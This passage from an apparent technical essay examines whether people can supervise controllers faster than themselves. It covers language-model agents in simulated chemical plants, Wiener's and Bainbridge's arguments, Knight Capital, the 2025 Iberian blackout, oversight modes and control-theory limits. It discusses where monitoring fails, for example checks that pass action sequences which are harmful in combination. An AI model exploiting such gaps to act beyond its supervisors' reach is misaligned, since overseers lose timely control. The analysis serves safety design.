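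The checking program stopped none of these sequences because it examined one action at a time, and each action was acceptable on its own. When Alhazmi removed the checks from the main model, the model again completed all 39 runs without a trip. Alhazmi reasonably takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own. But the trial gives little evidence that the checks work as protection, since they changed no outcome for the main model and let through the mistakes that mattered in the other runs.

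In the five scenarios that required no action, the models intervened in 42 of 60 runs across the four model setups, despite instructions to hold back when a disturbance would correct itself. Only one of the 42 ended in a trip, but a needless production cut would still cost money on a real plant. These results suggest that the models were worse at recognizing when the ordinary control loops could handle a disturbance than at rescuing the plant when the loops could not.

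### How much of the result is judgement

Alhazmi also wrote a much simpler program, a fixed table of rules that cuts production when the pressure is critical, switches on the protective components when alarms persist, and adjusts the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounds. With the same summary and permitted actions, the table also avoided all 15 trips. Every dangerous scenario could be solved with components that engineers had built in advance and basic control had left switched off.

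The choice of model made little difference either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about 7 cents a run and Sonnet-5 at high effort cost $2.32, and neither tripped the plant. Alhazmi concludes that the result depends on the surrounding system of summaries, permitted actions and instructions, and that the model is replaceable.

The models did better than the rule table at diagnosis. The main model identified the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, and the table in only 2. However, the scoring was generous, because a run counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses during it was right. A random pick from 12 diagnoses, one of them correct, would succeed 8 percent of the time with one guess but about 65 percent of the time with 12 guesses (1 − (11/12)¹²). The model was not guessing at random, but Alhazmi reports that the models' final diagnoses were less accurate.

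The rule table is also a weak baseline, because Alhazmi wrote it to respond to alarms, not to find causes. In a different simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz tried a fixed procedure that compared symptoms with a catalogue of faults. When the monitoring software first confirmed a problem, this procedure ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for the language model GPT-5 nano and 18 for the larger GPT-5 mini. Good diagnostic rules can therefore come close to a small language model when somebody has listed the possible faults.

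A correct diagnosis would be most valuable when the standard response is wrong, but Alhazmi's dangerous scenarios didn't test this. They also included no faulty sensors or stuck valves, so the trial didn't cover the case of the thermometer stuck at 115 °C while the reactor heats up.

The models also depended on people to decide what they should pay attention to. In one scenario, the plant had to change its product grade. The original summary listed the desired and actual grades side by side, yet the main model did nothing in all three runs, and the grade stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added a line stating the difference between the two, and the model brought the grade to within 0.2 points of the target. An experienced person would probably have worked out the difference unaided. Of the abilities that "smarter" can refer to, the model was good at acting on criteria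 people had given it and less reliable at forming them.

### Agents for broken equipment

Vyas and Mercangöz tested harder faults in OperAItor, their simulation of a plant that makes acetone from isopropanol. Pumps failed, a heater stuck at full power, a pressure sensor read too low and a drum leaked, sometimes two or three at once. Language-model agents (programs that use a language model to choose actions) could start standby pumps, change setpoints and reduce the feed, but could not bypass the safety system.

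The researchers compared five ways of checking an agent's proposals: applying any command the plant's interface could execute, asking the same language model to review the proposal, simulating the next 30 minutes, applying written rules about evidence and procedure, and combining the rules with a simulation. They also tried two schedules for GPT-5 nano, allowing it to decide either every five minutes while a fault persisted or only when something new happened. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped. Without an agent, it stopped in 18.

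| Model | No further check | Review by same model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, new events only | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than no agent. Failed pumps were usually easy to handle, since an agent only had to identify the pump and start its standby. The researchers ran each combination once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The larger differences suggest that written rules helped the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, although its rule-based setup also had different planning and instructions. Having the same model review the agent's work helped little, perhaps because it tends to make the same mistakes.

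The agents could also make matters worse. One scenario involved a leak in the reflux drum, which holds condensed liquid from the distillation column. An agent without further checks lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, so the level controller drew off more liquid. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the simulation, compared with 46 minutes with no agent. In further tests, the researchers gave the models more information about the control loops and the process, but the models often still proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already emptying.

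In the four scenarios where the condenser lost most of its cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If none did, the right decision was a controlled shutdown, and counting only the number of stops would penalize an agent for choosing it.

Vyas, Mercangöz and colleagues had set an easier task a few months earlier. They simulated a small mixing unit with four tanks and one stirred reactor, and the monitoring software identified the fault for the agents. The agents retrieved information about the equipment, proposed a recovery and tested it in simulation before anything changed in the plant. If they found no acceptable plan, a fixed fallback took over, and the researchers counted the run as a failure.

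On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs across five faults, and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The paper gives totals of 60 and 51 out of 60, which would match if they included ten runs without a fault.) On the reactor, the two models succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 runs. In one of the reactor faults, deposits gradually built up and weakened the cooling. An agent responded as a good supervisor might, by reducing the feed so that the reaction gave off less heat. This lowered production but stabilized the temperature.

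These success rates are higher than OperAItor's, but the agents did not have to find the fault, and there was only one fault at a time. GPT-4o-mini still made an elementary mistake on the mixing unit, where it often also switched on a weakened pump after the planning step had chosen a route around it. Asking it to try again helped with occasional errors but not with mistaken reasoning. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini never managed to correct a rejected proposal. Both studies used small, inexpensive models, so their failures do not limit what stronger models can do.

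Language models are also much slower than the regulatory loops beneath them. In the earlier study, recovery took an average of 31 to 54 seconds, depending on the model and the fault. In OperAItor, the average decision took from 8 seconds to almost 7 minutes, and the researchers paused the simulated plant while the agent decided. The fastest-acting fault, a failed reflux pump, would have stopped the plant in about seven minutes, so some of the slower setups would probably have decided too late. The reinforcement-learning controllers that run continuously can do a much narrower range of tasks than language models. A plant can combine the two, but its fastest controller would not be the one that diagnoses faults.

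### Comparison with human operators

None of the three simulation studies gave the same faults to human operators. Alhazmi's 3 trips in 156 runs are not comparable with HSE's planning assumption that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, because HSE's figure covers a single response to an alarm in a working control room. Alhazmi's runs each lasted 48 hours and gave the model several chances to correct itself, and many of the disturbances needed no response.

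Vyas and Mercangöz note that people could also attempt OperAItor's scenarios if they had the same information and time as the agents. The clock would have to keep running for both. The choice of operators would also matter, because even people with long experience of real plants would be unfamiliar with a simulated one. Alhazmi concedes that an operator's familiarity with a particular plant is most valuable where the plant differs from its simulator, and the 2026 tests largely avoided that situation. OperAItor's simulation check, for example, used an exact copy of the plant, including its faults.

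A trial on a real plant would be needed to find out how much performance the agents lose when the simulator is wrong. Alhazmi wrote in August 2026 that no published study had measured this loss for language-model control of this kind.

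## Supervising a controller that is faster than its supervisor

A controller may escape its supervisor's control just by finishing before the supervisor understands what it is doing, even if its judgment is no better than the supervisor's. Regulatory loops always act faster than people, usually without harm, so the difficulty is telling when the speed difference becomes dangerous.

### Wiener's argument from slowness

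Wiener allowed that people might sooner or later be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour. He doubted that they would understand it in time. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. People may need longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine needs to do it.
3. Criticism can prevent harm only if it arrives before the harm.
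4. Therefore people can lose effective control of a machine that they are still free to criticize and correct.

The argument does not assume that the machine is intelligent. Wiener compared the supervisor to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before touching the brake, so he will hit a wall 40 metres away however good his brakes are.

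The second premise varies most from case to case. A supervisor rarely needs to understand everything a machine is doing and may only need to know that something is wrong. The argument holds only where the supervisor would learn even this too late.

Wiener also explained why an off switch does not solve the problem. People adjust their actions to the information they receive, so a supervisor who can stop a machine may still not know when to do so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because no sensation indicates the body's position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to search his master's books for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before finding it.

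His last example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine is not especially fast, but the owner learns about sales even more slowly. The danger depends on how fast the machine acts compared with how fast its supervisor gets information and makes decisions.

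### A time budget

Engineers can apply Wiener's argument to a particular plant by comparing times. A supervisor can prevent harm only if

detection + diagnosis + action < time until the process reaches its limit

The action time includes the dead time (the delay between a control action and its first measurable effect) and the time the process then takes to recover. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) adopt a definition of meaningful human control that requires people to be able to make informed choices soon enough to get the result they want or limit the harm.

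Suppose a reactor trips at a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals, and an alarm sounds at 2,850 while the pressure is rising by 50 an hour. The supervisor has three hours before the reactor trips. Suppose also that the supervisor takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 40 to find the cause, and 10 to change the feed, and that the pressure takes another 30 to stop rising. The total is 82 minutes. If the first diagnosis is wrong, a second attempt takes another 80 minutes, which leaves 18 minutes before the trip.

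The three-hour estimate is based on a steady rise in pressure, but a reaction that gives off heat often speeds up as it warms. If the pressure rises by 50 kilopascals in the first hour and 100 in the second, the plant trips after two hours. A correct first diagnosis would still prevent the trip, but if it were wrong, the supervisor would not have time to make another.

If a failure lasts five seconds and the supervisor takes two seconds to notice the alarm and two more to press a button, one second remains for the diagnosis and for the process to respond. In that time the supervisor can at best carry out a rehearsed action. Greater intelligence would not help much, because a supervisor who diagnosed the reactor's problem ten times faster would still need four minutes.

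Supervisors who have only been watching a process also start with less information than operators who have been running it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for the process. They remember predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings. A supervisor who suddenly has to intervene has had no time to build this picture. Adding half an hour to the reactor example brings the total to 112 minutes, which fits easily into three hours but only barely into two.

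The controller may use up some of the time a supervisor has to respond before any alarm sounds. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a failure until it is beyond control, as with the deposits in the reactor's cooling jacket. She therefore recommended that the automatic system also watch for unusual changes in the variables. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, although engineers often admire people for getting worse gradually under strain.

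### Which failures to leave to people

Bainbridge gave rules for deciding who should respond to a failure:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time, operators may be able to buy some with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. If the failure calls for more actions than they can carry out in time, designers should automate some of them.
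- If the failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

The rule on practised responses is hard to satisfy because operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and designers must understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. Automatic responses, like those of the plant's safety system, also depend on designers understanding the failures this well.

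### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A trading program at the US broker Knight Capital met Wiener's description even though it had little or no judgement. The program, an order router, divided customers' orders for shares into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, reconstructs what went wrong.

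In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers, which kept some code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and did not retest the old code. On 1 August, a setting on the incoming orders activated it:

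- **From 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.
- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened, and senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. The faulty server was sending order after order for purchases and sales it had already completed.
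- **The next 45 minutes:** Technology staff searched for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code on those as well.

By the time the orders stopped, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on them. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

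Staff noticed the problem almost immediately after the opening but could not diagnose it. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. In the hour and a half before the opening, somebody who understood the e-mails could have dealt with the fault before it cost anything. Knight was able to act but lacked the information it needed, as in Wiener's comparison with ataxia.

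However, Knight could have stopped the router without diagnosing the fault. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, at about $2.5 million a second, a connected limit would have stopped the trading in roughly one second. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A person following a rule to disconnect first and investigate later could have prevented much of the loss, though not as much as the automatic limit.

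### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, after a morning of unsteady voltage. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessively high voltage. A panel of 49 experts investigated, and *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the failure to many interacting factors.

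Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing it.

#### The preceding half hour

According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the first significant oscillation of the morning began at 12:03. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds, a familiar pattern. Power Magazine reports that operators in Spain and France responded by reducing exports across the border, reconnecting transmission lines, and changing the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries.

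By 12:32 these measures had damped the oscillations, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was below 420 kilovolts. But they had also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) adds that low voltage during the oscillations had required operators to disconnect shunt reactors. The operators had enough time to detect, diagnose and correct the oscillations, but in doing so they reduced the margin against overvoltage.

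#### The final seconds

The voltage then rose faster than anyone could respond:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in the network |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
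| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage has collapsed to zero |

The last entry comes from NESO, the operator of Britain's grid.

Spanish operators switch shunt reactors on and off by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity connected and could not connect the rest in time. The first of the large disconnections came 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, and the lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds later. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain describes the time needed to decide and switch by hand as incompatible with the speed of events.

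But fast automatic equipment also helped spread the failure. Generators disconnected when the voltage became too high, and each one then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. ENTSO-E found that many of the protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest, also operated but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

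Bainbridge's rule for very fast failures therefore has to call for a reliable automatic response, one that suits the failure that actually happens. Spain's automatic responses did not suit the failure there. The panel recommended better automatic voltage control by generators and defence plans that account for rapid voltage changes. It also pointed to Spain's upper voltage limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room between normal operation and the level at which generators disconnect. A wider margin would have given both people and machines more time to respond.

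### Bainbridge's monitoring argument

Even a supervisor with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether the controller is right. Bainbridge's argument for this has five steps:

1. Designers install an automatic controller because it can do the job better than the operator.
2. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it more quickly than a person, taking more factors into account and applying the criteria more accurately.
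3. The supervisor therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. The supervisor can only judge, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable.
5. But if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is inadequate, the supervisor has to accept or reject them using that same inadequate judgement.

Bainbridge concluded that designers had given the human monitor an impossible task.

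Her third step applies even more strongly to learned controllers, such as those at the Fadhili gas plant, because nobody wrote down the rule they use to choose each adjustment. Wiener had already noticed a version of this problem. He thought that automatic programming left designers and operators without any effective understanding of many of the stages a machine goes through to reach its conclusions.

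The fifth step is weaker. Companies also install controllers because they are fast, steady and never need a break, none of which implies that the operator's judgement is poor. An operator who cannot find the best decision may still recognize a terrible one, just as someone who cannot drive a lorry can see that it is on the wrong side of the road.

A human can supervise a faster controller if the job is only to catch gross errors, but not if it requires verifying each calculation or choosing between two plausible decisions. As the controller improves, it makes fewer gross errors, and some of its correct decisions may look strange. The supervisor's general sense of what is acceptable then becomes a less reliable guide.

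### How long people can watch

A supervisor who could recognize a gross error still has to be watching when it happens. Bainbridge cites research Mackworth published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour, a sixteenth of an eight-hour shift, on a source of information where very little happens.

Operators who run a process by hand will notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, although they may miss changes in others. Supervisors of an automatic process do not need the readings to control it, so they lack that reason to look at them. Bainbridge expected them to monitor a controller less effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

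The obvious ways to keep supervisors alert have problems. Managers can require them to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers could make the computer fail more often, but the supervisors would stop trusting it. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which adding computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

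*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still lists long periods of passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited. The half-hour figure can't be applied directly to control rooms, where operators usually have other work that keeps them active, but it is a good reason not to rely on somebody watching a steady display for a rare fault.

### When checking is easier than deciding

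Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes about two dozen trial divisions, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a supervisor might be able to check decisions they could not have made.

Knight could have used a check like this. Dividing orders among exchanges is complicated, but comparing the number of shares sent with the number ordered takes only a subtraction. The SEC criticized the firm for having no control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

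Plant decisions are often harder to check. A supervisor can see immediately whether a proposed setpoint is within its limits. But choosing whether to cut the feed now or wait requires a prediction, and the supervisor never finds out what the other choice would have done. Actions that each look acceptable can also together cause a trip, as they did in Alhazmi's Tennessee Eastman trial. According to Gaube and colleagues, success in catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work.

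A computer can do a check as simple as Knight's subtraction continuously and in time. Monitoring of this kind is therefore possible, contrary to Bainbridge's claim, but that doesn't show that a person should do it.

### Letting alarms do the watching

Bainbridge accepted that automatic alarms have to do the routine monitoring because people cannot. She asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working, and suggested that designers might need "alarms on alarms".

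This need not go on forever. If one alarm misses 1 fault in 100 and a second, independent alarm also misses 1 in 100, together they will miss only 1 in 10,000. But if they share a sensor, its failure can disable both.

Alarms help operators detect a fault sooner but may not help them diagnose it. Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse operators, and she recommended adding software to analyse the alarms. Knight had the opposite problem, because its e-mails identified the faulty system but did not look like alarms.

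Designers also have to choose which quantity an alarm monitors and the threshold that triggers it. At 12:32 on the day of the Iberian blackout, the oscillations had ended and the voltage was well below the Spanish limit. An alarm set at that limit would have been silent less than a minute before the first large disconnection. An alarm that tracked the remaining capacity to absorb reactive power might have warned operators earlier, but someone would have had to think of installing it.

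### Slowing the controller down

Bainbridge argued that if supervisors must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, a supervisor who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the reasoning back to where the disagreement began.

The top layer of a plant's control hierarchy is slow enough for a supervisor to examine the setpoints from real-time optimization before the plant adopts them. Regulatory loops must respond too quickly for that kind of review. A flow controller that needed ten minutes for approval would be useless against a pressure drop that lasted ten seconds. Slowing the operators' computers would not have slowed the Iberian blackout, because the grid determined how fast it happened.

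Engineers can instead limit how quickly the controller may move the process, without slowing its calculations. If a controller can raise a reactor's temperature setpoint by at most 2 °C an hour and the safe limit is 10 °C away, it needs at least five hours to bring the setpoint to the limit, even if it keeps making the wrong decision. ENTSO-E found that some generators in Spain had no such limits and sometimes changed their output almost instantly, causing rapid changes in voltage.

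Such limits protect against the controller's own mistakes. They do not slow a leak or a runaway reaction, and they can delay a large correction when the process needs one quickly.

### Moving supervision to design and review

People who are too slow to supervise individual decisions can still set limits beforehand and study the results afterwards. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure:

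| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing routine; designers build in limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| In the loop | Approve important actions before the system carries them out | Restoring service after a failure |
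| In command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

A system may use several modes at once or switch between them. The first mode follows from the time budget, and the paper allows it only if the design assures safety without human intervention. The second is more doubtful because it leaves people to watch passively, which they do badly. Switching between modes also takes time. The Iberian grid went from apparently normal operation to total collapse in 90 seconds, too little time for people to take command.

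Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by who does it and over what period. Real-time overseers correct individual decisions. Systemic overseers, such as developers, look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that developers may have to build in protective limits before such a system is used.

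Neither framework has yet been shown to prevent accidents. Gaube and colleagues applied theirs to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it helped expose problems such as unclear responsibility, but did not measure whether it reduced errors or injuries. Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on earlier research and regulations, not an experiment. Neither paper specifies how many seconds or minutes a person needs before one mode should replace another, so engineers must work that out for each process.

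Knight's history also shows that more time is not enough. The firm had reviewed its trading controls in 2011, more than a year before the loss. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. If a second technician had checked the new code in July 2012, they could have found the missed server several days before the loss.

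A review after an accident can draw on the facts of the failure, which earlier reviewers have to imagine, but it comes too late to undo the harm. ENTSO-E's panel delivered its final report almost eleven months after the blackout. Reviews also have to be frequent enough to catch a problem in time. If a reactor's catalyst ages so that the controller's model becomes unsafe within six months, an annual review will come too late, but a monthly one should be soon enough. Similarly, a monthly sales report might have saved the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

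## What speed and intelligence cannot overcome

Faster calculation and better judgement can improve a controller's decisions, but they do not change how long cooling water takes to act, how far a valve can open or which quantities the plant's instruments measure. These limits apply to every controller and to an operator who works the valves by hand.

### Dead time

Suppose a reactor's temperature begins to drift upward by 0.5 °C a minute, and a change in the cooling valve takes 2 minutes to show in the temperature. Even a controller that detects the drift at once and makes exactly the right correction cannot affect the temperature during those 2 minutes, so it rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1 °C under any feedback controller. Cutting the computing time from one second to a millisecond reduces the rise by less than 0.01 °C.

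Real controllers do worse than this, partly because thermometers are noisy. If noise makes the reading fluctuate by 0.2 °C, the controller needs about 24 seconds to distinguish a drift of this size from noise, and the temperature drifts another 0.2 °C in that time. If it responded to every fluctuation instead, it would keep correcting errors that did not exist.

Reacting harder does not help either. Suppose that for every degree of error the controller adds enough cooling to lower the temperature by K degrees a minute. In a simple process where the temperature keeps moving until something stops it, the loop is stable only if

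K × dead time < π/2 ≈ 1.57

With 2 minutes of dead time, K must stay below about 0.79. At K = 1, the controller is still adding cooling when its earlier corrections arrive, and the temperature swings further each time. A controller with a good model can reduce the swings by keeping track of corrections that have yet to take effect, but it cannot make them arrive sooner.

Earlier warning can keep the drift below the 1 °C bound, which assumes that the controller detects a disturbance only from the reactor's own temperature. If warmer feed causes the drift, a thermometer on the feed pipe 3 minutes upstream lets the controller open the valve before the reactor starts to warm.

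### Bode's sensitivity integral

Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, found a more general limit. It concerns a quantity called sensitivity, which compares the error under feedback control with the error that the same disturbance would cause without it. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that control halves the error, and a sensitivity of 2 means that control doubles it. The value depends on how quickly the disturbance fluctuates, so engineers write it as |S(jω)|, where ω is the frequency in radians per second. (One full cycle is 2π radians, so 1 radian per second is a cycle every 6.3 seconds.)

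Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

An unstable pole p describes a deviation that grows as e^(pt) when nobody controls it. If a process has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where control reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must balance exactly for a stable process. For an unstable process, the amplification must exceed the reduction.

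For example, suppose a controller halves every disturbance below 1 radian per second in a stable process, and all the amplification is spread evenly between 1 and 3 radians per second. The reduction contributes ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the amplification must contribute 0.69 over a range twice as wide. The sensitivity in that range is therefore e^0.35, or 1.41, which makes disturbances there 41 percent larger. Cutting the slow disturbances to a tenth would raise that sensitivity to 3.2.

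In the printed version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt". He compared a control designer to a ditch digger, because the designer can move this quantity from one frequency to another but can never get rid of any.

The equation applies when the process and controller are linear and do not change over time, there is one measurement and one control signal, and the complete loop is stable. At high frequencies, the loop's response must also fall at least as fast as 1/ω². Grauer (2025) notes in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* that others have extended the integral to time delays and to systems with several inputs and outputs. A learned controller is usually nonlinear, so the equation describes it only approximately, for small deviations from one operating condition.

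All the useful reduction and nearly all the amplification have to fit inside the range of frequencies over which the loop behaves as designed, which Stein called the available bandwidth. Because the integral runs to infinity, a designer could in theory spread the amplification too thinly over an endless range of frequencies for anyone to notice. Stein pointed out that this would require the loop to respond very precisely at those frequencies, which no hardware does. Valves and motors lag, computers take samples at intervals, and nobody knows accurately how the process behaves at high speed.

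### An aircraft too unstable to fly by hand

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose pitched up, the extra lift pushed it up further. At some speeds its unstable pole was about 6 radians per second, so without control a small pitch error doubled in 0.12 seconds. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second.

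The right-hand side of Bode's equation is then π × 6 = 18.8. If the designers spread this evenly over the available bandwidth and ask for no reduction anywhere, the sensitivity is

e^(18.8/40) ≈ 1.6

Just keeping the aircraft from diverging would make disturbances across the whole range at least 60 percent larger than without feedback. The designers also wanted good performance up to about 3 radians per second. Grauer writes Stein's formula for that case as e^((πp + 3)/40), which gives a peak of 1.73. Stein quoted about 1.75.

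A peak this high left little room for error. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, and Stein's best idealized design reached 35. Several teams had used the most advanced design software of the time to look for a controller that met the rules, and had argued over who was doing it wrong, but none found one. The X-29 flew with a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

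Grauer, an engineer at NASA, used detailed models of the aircraft and found that Stein's bandwidth of 40 radians per second was right but his explanation for it was wrong. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer traced it to the control law and the actuators that move the control surfaces. In one flight condition, the bandwidth was about 25 with idealized sensors and 16 with the real sensors and filters. An extra term that reacts to how fast the pitch rate is changing then raised it to about 40. Stein was mistaken in saying that the available bandwidth does not depend on the controller. By the formula above, a bandwidth of 25 would have meant a peak of 2.4.

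Good design improved the aircraft considerably, but the integral had the same value in all three versions, as Bode's equation requires. Grauer's models gave peaks from 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the flight condition and control mode. He concluded that Stein's method is useful for insight but too imprecise for designing a controller.

The same arithmetic shows why the X-29 needed a machine to fly it. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, and estimated that a person can control such a system accurately only up to 10 or 15 radians per second. The smallest possible sensitivity for a human pilot is therefore between 3.5 and 6.6, and any small mistake would end in a crash. Bode's integral applies to both the pilot and the computer, but the computer has a much larger safety margin because its bandwidth is greater.

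### Too little force and too few responses

A controller is also limited by the strength of the equipment it operates. Suppose a reactor is unstable, so that every degree above the setpoint makes the temperature rise by an extra 0.1 °C a minute, and fully opening the cooling valve can lower it by 1 °C a minute. At 10 °C above the setpoint, the two effects cancel. At 12 °C above it, the temperature rises by 0.2 °C a minute even with the valve fully open, and the rise accelerates, so no decision about the valve can bring the reactor back.

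Stein's example was the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. He estimated the unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 radians per second, comparable to that of a ten-foot stick, which a person can balance. Faster thinking would not have helped in the last seconds, because the automatic controller was already driving in all the control rods available to it as fast as they would go. The power still rose to perhaps 100 times the reactor's rating. (Stein's account is simplified. Later investigators found that the rods' graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction.) Operators had earlier switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down, and Stein thought they could have saved it until quite late.

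The Swedish Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as its controller commanded. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign succeeded. As with the X-29, people found a better controller that worked within the limit.

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a controller has, rather than how strong they are. Suppose a disturbance can warm a reactor by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, and the controller can either do nothing or cool the reactor by 4 degrees. The table gives the final error in each case.

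| Disturbance | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cooling | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
| Extra cooling | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |

A good policy for the controller is to leave the first four disturbances alone and cool for the others, but this still produces four different errors, from +1 to +4. No other policy produces fewer. Each row contains any given error at most once, so with two rows, the same final error can result from at most two disturbances. Eight disturbances therefore produce at least 8/2 = 4 different errors. The disturbances have log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the responses remove log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and 2 bits remain.

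An introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* applies the law to brains and machines equally, and adds that even a genius cannot escape it. If two controllers have the same two responses, a brilliant one does no better than a simple one that has learned the right policy. The brilliant controller may, however, find responses that others overlooked, for example by combining devices. Two independent on-off devices give four combinations, and three give eight, which is enough in principle for all eight disturbances.

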